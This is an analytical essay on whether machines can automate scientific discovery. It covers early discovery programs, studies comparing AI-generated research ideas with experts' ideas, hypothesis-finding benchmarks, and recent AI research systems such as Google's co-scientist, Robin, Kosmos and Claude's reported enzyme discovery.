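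They also conceded that the goal in science is often vaguer than in a puzzle. The astronomers who found Neptune knew they were looking for an object that would explain oddities in the orbits of other planets. Darwin was looking only for some order in a confusing mass of facts about living things and fossils.

### What the early programs did, and what people gave them

The program DENDRAL had to work out how a compound's atoms were joined, using the compound's formula and data from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. There are 75 ways to join 10 carbon and 22 hydrogen atoms, and 366,319 ways to join 20 carbon and 42 hydrogen atoms, even if we ignore mirror images. DENDRAL used the spectrum to rule some groups of atoms in or out, generated the structures that were still possible, predicted how each would break up, and ranked them by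 how well the predictions matched the measurements.

DENDRAL's makers included Joshua Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize, and Carl Djerassi, a co-inventor of the contraceptive pill (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023, *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*). They supplied the rules for how atoms bond and how molecules break, so the program could only propose structures of a kind that chemists already recognised.

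BACON, which Langley wrote, looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other. If one rose while the other fell, it tried multiplying them. If the result was the same in every row, it had found a law. Here is how this works for the planets' distances from the sun (D, where the Earth's is 1) and the years they take to go round it (P):

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
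|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. Bridewell (2010), in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, recalls that most academics had believed discovery needed a "divine spark", and that programs like BACON did a lot to change their minds.

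BACON's task was much easier than Kepler's, though. Somebody had already chosen distance and orbital period as the quantities to compare and given the program two clean columns of figures. Kepler had spent years on other ideas, including one in which the five regular solids determined the spacing of the planets.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for hypotheses that people had missed because the evidence was split between two sets of papers. In 1986 he noticed that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually thick blood. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. Almost nobody had read both, so Swanson proposed that fish oil might help. Three years later a small clinical trial found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease.

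Swanson did much of this first search himself. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that lists the terms two sets of papers have in common. A person still chose the disease and decided which shared terms were meaningful.

Swanson's hypothesis and some of Adam's hypotheses about yeast were new, so Popper's side was wrong if it meant that no procedure can lead to a new hypothesis. But in each case people had supplied the question and the terms for answering it. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) makes the same criticism of Simon and Langley's work, which it describes as dealing with the easy problem of optimisation.

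Later systems have much the same limit. In *Automating the Practice of Science* (2024), Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, including Ross King, looked at Adam, the A-Lab and AutoRA, a program that runs behavioural experiments online. They concluded that people had set the range of possible experiments and explanations for all such systems.

### Too many hypotheses, and too many that fit

If a disease depends on three genes out of 1,000, there are about 166 million possible combinations. If it depends on five, there are about 8 trillion. That is too many to test one at a time, and the number of possible hypotheses is even larger because the genes can interact in different ways.

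Several hypotheses may also fit the same data. The numbers 2, 4, 8 could begin a series that doubles each time, which would make the next number 16. They also fit the formula n² − n + 2, which gives 14. Both rules are simple, and thinking about the first three numbers can't show which is right.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Existential Theory of Research*, studies both difficulties in an idealised model, where discovery means finding the few factors that explain a set of measurements. If k factors out of N matter, the number of measurements needed to identify them reliably grows roughly in line with:

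k × log(N ÷ k)

Going from three genes to five multiplies the number of combinations by about 50,000 but raises this quantity by only about half. So a vast number of hypotheses doesn't necessarily require a vast amount of data. But finding the simplest explanation that fits exactly can take an impractical amount of computing time in the worst cases. And with too few measurements, two equally simple explanations can both fit perfectly, and then no algorithm can tell them apart.

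Simon responded to the size of the hypothesis space by arguing that a good search examines very little of it. AlphaZero plays superb chess without examining most possible games, and Majumdar's worst cases may not be typical. Kitano would go further and have machines generate and check as many hypotheses as possible. Zenil and colleagues, who include Kitano and King, want software to search the space in a closed loop and reach parts that people might never explore.

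When too many hypotheses fit, researchers can narrow them down with an experiment for which they predict different results, such as asking for the fourth number. Programs can choose such experiments, but only by comparing explanations they already have. Musslick and colleagues describe simulations in which a program learned more from experiments chosen at random than from those it chose using its theory. This can happen when the theory is wrong, because the program then keeps looking in the wrong place.

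### Concepts that nobody has supplied

BACON could never have found Kepler's law in a table that listed only the planets' colours. A good explanation may also require a concept that nobody has thought of, in which case no search through existing concepts will find it.

The way we describe something affects how complicated it looks. A pure musical note is simple to describe by its pitch and loudness, but describing it by the air pressure at each moment would take thousands of numbers. Majumdar shows that in his model, a simple truth nearly always looks as complicated as possible in a badly matched description, so finding it would take far more data. We can't tell from his model how often this happens in real science.

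Kureha (2023), in *Implications of Automating Science*, approaches the problem through the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity. One is combining familiar ideas, as Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's. Another is exploring the possibilities that existing rules allow, which computers do well. The last is changing the rules themselves. Astronomers had assumed for centuries that planets move in circles, and Kepler found his first law by trying ellipses instead.

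A program can change the rules if it knows what they are. Euclid listed his postulates, so a program could drop each in turn and see what geometry was left. Mathematicians discovered new geometries by dropping the postulate about parallel lines. Kureha objects that in most sciences nobody has a complete list of assumptions to drop. This makes radical discoveries hard for people too, and he thinks it may be why so many have depended on accidents.

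Simon and colleagues had a partial answer in BACON.4, a version of their program with a rule for introducing hidden properties, which let it add a quantity that wasn't in the original table. Mass is an example of such a property. If we join two blocks with a spring, stretch it and let go, the ratio of the blocks' starting accelerations is always the same for that pair. With 100 blocks, there are 4,950 pairs and so 4,950 ratios to record. But if we give each block its own number, which we call its mass, we can work out all the ratios from 100 numbers. BACON.4 could introduce a property like this only because its makers had foreseen that one might be useful. Zenil and colleagues mention a more flexible program, Eurisko, that could rearrange its own search space.

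Language models have much less trouble with vocabulary, since they can write about any concept a person could put into words. It is less clear whether they will propose an idea that contradicts what they have read. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on published papers learns to favour the consensus. Training on people's preferences may narrow its ideas further.

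Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers thought impossible. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded it. That may be right, but they didn't test it, and most of Shechtman's colleagues also rejected his result. The discovery depended on one stubborn person, and we don't know how often a large, varied group of machines would include one that persisted in the same way.

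### Which question was worth asking?

A program that tests hypotheses needs a hypothesis, and a program that generates hypotheses needs a question. In *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, Takagi (2023) points out that nobody knows the minimum input a program needs to generate questions. He found far fewer attempts to automate question generation than hypothesis generation. Agents have since begun to choose their own questions, but the papers they wrote were of workshop standard at best.

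The first difficulty is recognising what is unknown. A useful question has to be about something humanity doesn't know, not just something missing from the machine's data. Adam rediscovered the roles of six yeast genes because those roles, though already known, were missing from its data.

Telling which unknowns matter is even harder. Takagi notes that fundamental research often looks useless at first and turns out to be essential later. Shechtman received his Nobel Prize 29 years after his observation. A machine can't learn by trial and reward if it has to wait that long to find out whether it chose a good question. If it chose one today, it would get its first feedback in 2055.

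Old records could shorten the wait for feedback. We already know how the questions researchers pursued in the 1980s turned out, so a machine could practise guessing which ones were fruitful, much as chess players train by guessing a grandmaster's next move. But the records are poor training material. They contain no results for the questions nobody pursued, some of which may have been the best. A language model's training data also covers what happened next, so the model may reproduce the answer instead of predicting it. And we would need a way to score the old questions. Counting citations would teach the machine to pick popular topics.

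Bisht and colleagues suggest training on public reviews of papers and research proposals instead. Reviews of proposals are especially useful because the reviewers judge an idea before anyone knows the result. This would give a machine many thousands of examples without the wait, and the machine might weigh the same considerations more consistently than the reviewers. But it would learn what reviewers like, and reviewers often disagree.

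People also disagree about what makes a question good. Takagi lists criteria researchers use, such as whether they can answer the question, whether it challenges common assumptions and whether it serves a practical goal. People weigh these differently, and he doesn't think they always weigh them well. Machines might weigh them better, since they have no reputations or habits to protect, but someone would still have to define what counts as better.

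### What laboratories don't write down

Bisht and colleagues' main example is solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid that carries charge in an ordinary lithium battery with a solid. Chemists who work on such solids learn which published recipes tend to leave impurities, which suppliers' ingredients behave oddly and which impressive measurements come from the shape of the sample. They rarely publish any of this. Several groups may also have given up on a material without reporting it, in which case a machine that has read every paper would still rate it as worth trying.

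Journals prefer to publish successes, so a model trained on them sees very few examples of a scientist dropping a bad idea. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li, in which language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed the signs that a hypothesis was wrong. The lack of published failures may partly explain this, though the study doesn't rule out other causes.

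There is good evidence that failures are worth recording. In 2016 a group of chemists trained a model on their own unpublished failed reactions, and it did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making a family of new compounds. A robotic laboratory can keep such records automatically, as the one at Chalmers does. Bisht and colleagues want a public register in which AI systems enter every hypothesis before they test it. Each entry would take a program only a moment, and the register would collect failures for other systems to learn from and show how many attempts came before each success.

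Craft knowledge is harder to capture. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that experts know things they can't put into words, such as what makes a curve look wrong. Bisht and colleagues suggest filming experiments and having experienced researchers explain them, which would be expensive. But Polanyi's argument is about what people can put into words, and a machine may be able to learn without written instructions. Neural networks already learn to distinguish dog breeds by training on labelled photographs, without anyone describing the differences. A machine that has run enough of its own experiments might learn to recognise a suspicious curve in the same way.

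### When the easy measurement becomes the goal

People commit the McNamara fallacy when they measure what is easy to measure and end up treating everything else as unimportant. It is named after Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary whose critics accused him of judging the Vietnam War by its statistics. Bisht and colleagues think AI encourages this fallacy in science, because a learning system needs plenty of data and a number to optimise.

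A battery material has to conduct ions well, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, and be feasible to manufacture. Conductivity is comparatively easy to turn into a target. A program such as MatterGen can propose materials with properties that a person specifies, but it doesn't identify which property is limiting progress in the field.

Bisht and colleagues cite the best evidence that this affects whole fields, a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6% as scientists adopted AI. The productivity figures may partly reflect which scientists took up AI. The narrowing is small, but it suggests that AI has drawn people towards subjects with plenty of data.

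People have this problem too. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that scientists often choose safe projects because their careers depend on steady results. A machine has no career, so it could take on a risky project. They reply that we should compare machines with science as a whole, where rivals check and criticise each other's work. That comparison seems fair, but it supports having many different machines and critics as much as it supports keeping people in charge.

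### A thousand candidates, ten of them true

Language models can propose hypotheses at almost no cost, so the main expense is now finding out which ones are true. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and each test costs $5,000. Testing them all would cost $5 million, or $500,000 for each true hypothesis.

A screen could reduce this. It might be a second model or a panel of experts who read each proposal and decide whether it deserves a test. Suppose it keeps 80% of the true hypotheses and 10% of the false ones:

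- true hypotheses kept: 10 × 0.8 = 8
- false hypotheses kept: 990 × 0.1 = 99

The laboratory now has 107 hypotheses to test, at a cost of $535,000. It finds eight true ones, which works out at about $67,000 each. Some changes would help much more than others:

| Situation | Tests | True findings | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 1,000 | 10 | $500,000 |
| With the screen | 107 | 8 | $67,000 |
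| Ten times as many candidates, equally good | 1,070 | 80 | $67,000 |
| Ten times as many candidates, but only 20 true | 1,014 | 16 | $317,000 |
| The original 1,000, with a screen that keeps only 1% of false ones | 18 | 8 | $11,000 |

Once proposals are plentiful, the main constraint is judging them. Producing more candidates of the same quality doesn't make a true finding cheaper, and a laboratory that can afford only 107 tests gets no benefit from them. If the extra candidates are worse, each finding costs more. A stricter screen cuts the cost per finding by five-sixths. Better proposals also help: doubling the number of true hypotheses in the original thousand would bring the cost down to about $36,000.

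Machines may become good at this kind of judgement. Musslick and colleagues mention BrainGPT, a language model with extra training on neuroscience papers, which predicted the results of neuroscience experiments better than human experts did. But a model like this judges a hypothesis by what earlier papers would lead us to expect, so it may reject the surprising ones that would teach us most.

In the example, the screen rejects 893 hypotheses, including two that are true, and the laboratory wouldn't notice the loss because nobody tests them. Checking all 893 to recover those two would cost almost $4.5 million. The laboratory therefore gets plenty of feedback about false hypotheses the screen accepts, but almost none about true ones it rejects. If the screen is trained only on that feedback, it will tend to reject more hypotheses.

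### Which obstacles could better machines remove?

Some of these difficulties would remain no matter how good machines became. If two hypotheses predict the same results for every experiment done so far, only a new experiment can distinguish between them. Nobody can be sure in 2026 what a question will lead to in 2055. Data alone can't determine whether a battery should be cheap or easy to recycle, because that depends on what people want.

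But the first two limits apply to human scientists as much as to machines, so they are no reason to think that people will stay ahead. The third does give people a special role, since it concerns what people want. Musslick and colleagues conclude that people should always have some part in choosing research goals. A machine could still choose most of its own questions once people had told it what they cared about.

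Missing records of failure are a practical problem, which laboratories could start to solve by keeping and sharing better data. Poor use of evidence may be another. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their conclusions after a refutation in only 26% of cases. The choice of underlying language model explained 41.4% of the variation in success, while the software around it explained only 1.5%.

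Bisht and colleagues conclude from these figures that better software around a model won't fix its reasoning. That is reasonable, but the same figures suggest that a better model might. They reply that more training on published successes can't teach a model what failures would. This objection is weaker if the model also learns from its own experiments, and they recommend training in scientific simulators, where a model can be wrong thousands of times at little cost. They claim only that an autonomous AI scientist would need a different design, not that it is impossible. They also exclude mathematics because it has proof checkers.

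It is hard to say how difficult inventing new concepts will be to automate. Ada Lovelace objected in the 19th century that a machine can only do what people have programmed it to do. Alan Turing replied that nobody can be sure their own original work didn't grow from what their teachers had taught them. Kureha agrees that no sound argument rules out creative machines in principle, but he thinks we know too little about how people form new concepts to build the ability deliberately. We may not need to know, since AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions without being told how. But AlphaZero got feedback on its judgements within minutes, whereas it can take a generation to find out whether a new scientific concept is any good.

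## How good are the hypotheses that machines propose?

An expert can judge in a few minutes whether a research idea sounds good. Carrying it out takes weeks, and finding out whether it is both true and new can take years. Since 2024, researchers have applied all three tests to machine-generated ideas, which have done best on the quick expert judgment.

### Ideas on paper

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University released the first large blind comparison of human and machine ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 language-technology researchers to write up one idea each, on topics such as reducing bias in language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote up ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who wrote them, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10.

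Reviewers rated the machine's ideas as more novel than the experts', with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84. They also found the machine's ideas more exciting and slightly less feasible, though the difference in feasibility could easily be due to chance.

The experts' ideas may not have been their best. Most of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of ideas they had had. The reviewers agreed on which ideas belonged in the better half only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agent generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct.

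In 2025 the same three researchers published a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from either a machine or an expert. Each person spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

Scores for the machine's ideas fell much further than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The machine's lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures, though 43 projects are too few to be sure that they were better. Someone reading a proposal has to imagine the results, so a bold claim scores well until somebody runs the experiment. If that explains the drop, a proposal's high novelty score is a poor guide to whether the idea deserves a hundred hours of work.

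### Copies that software didn't catch

Reviewers can also mistake an old idea for a new one. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science tested this in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, also from 2025. They gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI and asked them to search for earlier work that each document resembled.

The experts judged that 24% of the AI documents either paraphrased an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers. The documents didn't credit their sources, and plagiarism software failed to flag them because it looks for matching words, while these documents copied the substance in different words.

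The remaining 76% resembled existing work to varying degrees, and only a few seemed completely new. This is consistent with the Stanford result, because nobody can remember every paper in a large field, and a reviewer who has never seen the original will score a disguised copy as novel.

### A machine as the judge

Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model to score ideas. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set 100 tasks in machine learning, half taken from conference workshops' calls for papers and half from open problems listed in surveys. Each proposal had to fit within eight weeks, 200 hours of GPU time, $200 for language model use and 40 hours of human labelling.

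Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on twelve criteria. Four covered validity, such as whether an experiment could prove the idea wrong, four covered feasibility, and four covered different kinds of novelty. A novelty score of 3 meant roughly the level of a solid conference paper.

In one comparison of eight idea-generating systems, all running on the same model, most scored close to 5 for validity and feasibility. Their novelty scores were mostly between 3 and 4, but on one novelty measure, whether the idea moves a problem to a genuinely new setting, the best system averaged only 1.87.

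A score of 3 from this judge is hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues checked the judge against reviewers' comments on 600 real papers, and its scores for novelty of problem and method were within one point of the reviewers' on 94% to 97% of papers. But the reviewers had only written comments, which Gemini 3.7 Flash itself turned into scores. The average was also close to 3, so a judge that gave every paper a 3 would have been within one point unless the comments implied a 1 or a 5. The two scores matched exactly only about half the time.

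The choice of model affected scores more than the choice of system around it. With the best system, overall scores ranged from 1.84 for Llama 4 Scout, an older Meta model, to 4.31 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was also the judge. When OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was the judge instead, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, came first. Llama 4 Scout came last with both judges, so the large gap is probably real, but the order at the top may reflect each judge's bias toward ideas like its own.

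The benchmark has no ideas written by people, so the closest comparison is with the 600 real papers. The judge gave those papers an average of about 3 for novelty of method and the best system's proposals an average of 3.95. But the judge saw only the title and abstract of each paper and the full text of each proposal, so the difference is weak evidence that the proposals were more novel.

### Twelve models with much the same ideas

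A laboratory could use several models to avoid the repetition that the Stanford group found. In an experiment they call the "hypothesis hivemind", Bisht and colleagues tested how much this would help. They used 102 papers on materials science and biology, and 12 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model read each paper and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond it, ten separate times. The models also did an easier task, working out a paper's original hypothesis from a summary of its experiments. The two tasks produced 24,480 hypotheses.

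To measure similarity, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar lists. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two hypotheses, their similarity is:

(**a** · **b**) ÷ (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

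| Two new hypotheses from | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, about the same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Models from different companies, about the same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Any models, about different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Switching to another company's model made hypotheses about the same paper only slightly less alike. For the materials papers, similarity fell about a quarter as much as it did between hypotheses about different papers. For the biology papers, it fell less than a sixth as much.

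The researchers also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contains. They put all the similarities in a ten-by-ten table, divided it by ten, and calculated the table's eigenvalues (λ), which show how far the set varies in independent directions. The estimate, called the Vendi score, is:

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

On a measure of variety, ten identical hypotheses would score 1, and ten with nothing in common would score 10. Ten hypotheses from one model about one materials paper scored 2.9. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised the score only to 3.6. For biology, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

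No human scientists took part, so we don't know whether ten of them would have done better. People who read the same paper might well come up with similar next steps. The instructions also pushed the models toward similar hypotheses, because each model had to write a single sentence "grounded in a gap or open question identified in the paper", and most papers mention only a few. Embeddings are also a rough measure of similarity. Most embedding programs would rate "this drug raises blood pressure" and "this drug lowers blood pressure" as very similar, even though they are opposite hypotheses.

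The closest Bisht and colleagues come to a human comparison is citing a study by other researchers that asked people and language models to name words as unrelated to each other as possible. The best models scored below the average for the top half of the people, though they may still have beaten the average person. The task is also very different from forming a hypothesis.

Even so, the result suggests that running many copies or many brands of model may add less variety than hoped. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that when a survey listed several open problems, the eight systems running on one model chose the most popular problem 59% of the time. With eight different models, the figure was still 40%.

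### Laws that somebody has hidden

Testers who already know the answer can check whether a hypothesis is correct instead of judging whether it sounds good. NewtonBench, a benchmark released in 2025, tests whether AI agents can discover altered physical laws, so they can't succeed by recalling a textbook. For example, gravity might weaken with distance at a different rate than it really does. The agent chooses two masses and a distance, the computer returns the force, and after a limited number of experiments the agent has to state the law.

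In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, released in November, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three models on NewtonBench and two similar tests. In the first of these two, the agent has to find the formula for the speed of an enzyme-controlled reaction. In the second, it watches particles move in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics. The researchers first ran the models with simple software that let them alternate between thinking and experimenting, then added a program called EpiCompass.

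EpiCompass keeps a record of every hypothesis the agent considers. After each experiment, it checks which results support or contradict each hypothesis, and the model updates its confidence in each one. The record also lists what remains unexplained. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, the model writes four and picks one based on the evidence and how much new ground it covers. Before the agent submits an answer, it must review the whole record again.

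| Correct answers, without → with EpiCompass | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Muse Glimmer (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered physical laws (NewtonBench) | 47% → 61% | 38% → 53% | 67% → 72% |
| Enzyme reactions | 64% → 79% | 88% → 90% | 69% → 85% |
| Simulated worlds, first attempt | 0% → 3% | 6% → 15% | 0% → 3% |

The models did well on simple problems and badly on complicated ones. On NewtonBench, Muse Glimmer found the equation 94% of the time when it was easy and stood alone, but only 12.5% of the time when it was hard and part of a complex system. EpiCompass raised the lower rate only to about 17%.

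The researchers reviewed 243 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for errors. In 25% of them, the model produced a claim that its own data didn't support. In 17%, it considered too few kinds of explanation, and in 16% it identified evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. EpiCompass cut the last figure to under 10% but barely improved the range of explanations. Generating more hypotheses didn't help much either. On the enzyme test, accuracy rose when the model wrote four hypotheses at a time instead of one or two, but stayed about the same with up to 16.

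These gains suggest that the software around a model can matter more than it did in the study of 25,000 agent runs, where it explained only 1.5% of the variation in success. But better software mostly helped the models handle evidence, and a model can find a formula that fits the data better without having a better idea of why it fits. In the simulated worlds, EpiCompass made Gemini 3.7 Flash's predictions of the particles' movements ten times more accurate, while its written explanations scored slightly lower.

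Yu and colleagues didn't test people on these problems, so the percentages don't show where the models fall in the human range.

### Guessing how an experiment will turn out

Researchers have compared machines directly with specialists on a narrower skill, predicting the result of an experiment that someone else designed. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues gave 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and the other identical except for altered results. The neuroscientists picked the real one 63% of the time, while language models averaged 81%. BrainGPT, a model further trained on neuroscience papers, did about three percentage points better than the model it was based on.

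The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the words of the two versions and counted the more probable version as the model's choice. So the test rewards a good sense of what neuroscientists usually find.

Predicting which of two ideas will work better is closer to what a laboratory needs. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts and models could pick the method that had done better in tests from pairs described in AI papers. On a sample about language technology, 25 experts were right 49% of the time, about chance. A model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with help from a program that looked up papers, was right 64% of the time. It reached 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, where models without the special training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance.

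This is a good example of a machine moving quickly from competence to expertise in a task where experience teaches people little, since researchers rarely find out which of two untried ideas would have worked. Wen's group also tested the system on unpublished ideas, including some written by AI, and it was right 64% of the time. At that rate it would make many mistakes if used to screen ideas, but it would still do better than the experts.

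### Google's AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A scientist describes a goal, and several agents built on Gemini then work on it:

1. One agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses.
2. Another criticises them and looks for earlier work.
3. A third runs a tournament, in which hypotheses meet in pairs and a model decides which is better. The winners gain points and the losers drop them, as in chess.
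4. Further agents combine and improve the leading hypotheses, which then re-enter the tournament.

The ratings rose the longer the system ran, but the model was rating its own ideas, so the experiments are better evidence.

The best-known case concerns pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside shells they take from viruses. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues had spent years working out how one family of these pieces gets into so many species. They had found that this family builds its own shells and attaches tails from different viruses, and a virus's tail determines which bacteria it can infect. They hadn't yet published this when they asked the co-scientist the same question. Two days later, it returned several hypotheses, with the right one ranked first.

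The confirmation was solid, since the experiments had already been done and the system couldn't have read about them. It is less clear how much the system had to work out for itself. New Scientist later reported that it had been given a 2023 paper by the same group containing an important part of the answer. Penadés said that the pieces had all been published separately and the system had put them together. Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome in the same way, and people had missed many such connections before.

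Google's other two tests looked for new uses for existing drugs. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, several of the drugs the system suggested slowed the growth of cancer cells in a dish. For liver scarring, Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford tested drugs aimed at three kinds of target the system had proposed, and the drugs for two of the three reduced scarring in small clumps of lab-grown liver tissue. But Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to act against scarring. In all three of Google's tests, the scientists who checked the hypotheses were working with the company.

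### Robin and Kosmos

In May 2025 FutureHouse announced Robin, which also analyses the results of its experiments. The group asked it for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Robin read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. It suggested drugs that might do this. People tested them on cells in a dish, and one worked. Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment to see which genes the drug affected, and proposed more drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma.

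Robin went through the loop twice and improved its answer, which the Chalmers system did not do for most of its hypotheses. FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before, but researchers had already studied drugs of the same type in other eye diseases, so the proposal was a small step. The result also comes from FutureHouse's own experiments on cells, and many drugs that work in a dish fail in patients.

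Kosmos, built by a company that grew out of FutureHouse, followed in November 2025. It runs for up to 12 hours on a dataset that a scientist supplies, switching between analysing the data and reading papers, and then writes a report. The developers presented seven discoveries. Three matched findings that people had already made but that Kosmos hadn't looked up, and the developers described the other four as new.

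Kosmos's makers also had independent scientists check 102 statements from its reports, and 79% were found accurate. The figure was 86% for statements about the data and 82% for statements about the literature, but only 58% for statements that interpreted the two together. A new hypothesis is usually an interpretation of this kind, so a scientist reading a Kosmos report has to be most suspicious of the interpretations, even though they are the most interesting parts.

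### Who found the repeats?

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its scientists gave Claude only "high-level direction", asking it to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20, and wrote a report on each.

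One agent found an unusual repeating pattern in raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, argue that their agent differs from ordinary software for searching DNA. Such software sorts sequences by features that people have chosen in advance, so it misses oddities nobody foresaw. The agent spotted an anomaly it hadn't been told to look for, which is some evidence against the worry that language models will ignore anomalies.

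Anthropic's scientists then showed in laboratory experiments that infected bacteria copy the repeats into many separate pieces of RNA. The scientists don't know what ART does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding "preliminary" but told the UN Security Council that it might be a new way to edit genes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. In comments that Anthropic released, Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". Other scientists have not yet reviewed the paper.

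The enzyme was already known. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic claimed only to be the first to recognise what surrounds it: the repeats and a second protein whose function is unknown.

It is disputed whether Claude made this discovery on its own. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (Irish Times, 2026) quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen, who said that his team had studied the same system for four years, that it had been sharing its findings with Claude, and that Anthropic's discovery matched its work.

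If he is right about the match, Claude wasn't the first to find the system. It could still have found it independently, which would be just as impressive technically, because the agent would have done in a day what took experts much longer. But if anything the Copenhagen team told Claude ended up in the model's training data, the result would be very weak evidence of Claude's ability to discover things. The agents' transcripts can't settle this, because they show what an agent looked at but not where its sense of what was interesting came from.

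The finding's importance is a separate question. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes a widely shared post by a biologist who said that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. CRISPR's history supports them, because scientists noticed its repeats in 1987 and took about 25 years to turn them into a tool. Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Human researchers were therefore already looking in the same area.

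### Have newer models made the ideas better?

The clearest improvement is in the written proposals. Those from newer models make sense, fit a budget and could be proved wrong, and the gap between Llama 4 Scout and the recent models in AlphaIdeaBench is too large to blame on a biased judge. We don't know whether these better proposals would hold up when carried out. The Stanford follow-up tested ideas from a model released in 2024, so it doesn't show how ideas from 2026 models would fare.

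Machines' ideas may not have become any more varied. The Stanford group's agent repeated its own ideas in 2024, and 12 newer models repeated each other's in 2026, though the two studies measured repetition differently.

The improvement is uneven when the machine has to find a hidden law. Gemini 3.7 Flash did much better than the smaller and older Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on enzyme reactions and simulated worlds, but worse on NewtonBench, where it found 38% of the laws and the older model found 47%. The newer model may have settled on an answer too soon. The NewtonBench paper had earlier reported that stronger models did worse when they could run code, because they stopped exploring and refined the formula they had. Both Gemini models are fairly small, and the largest models might do better.

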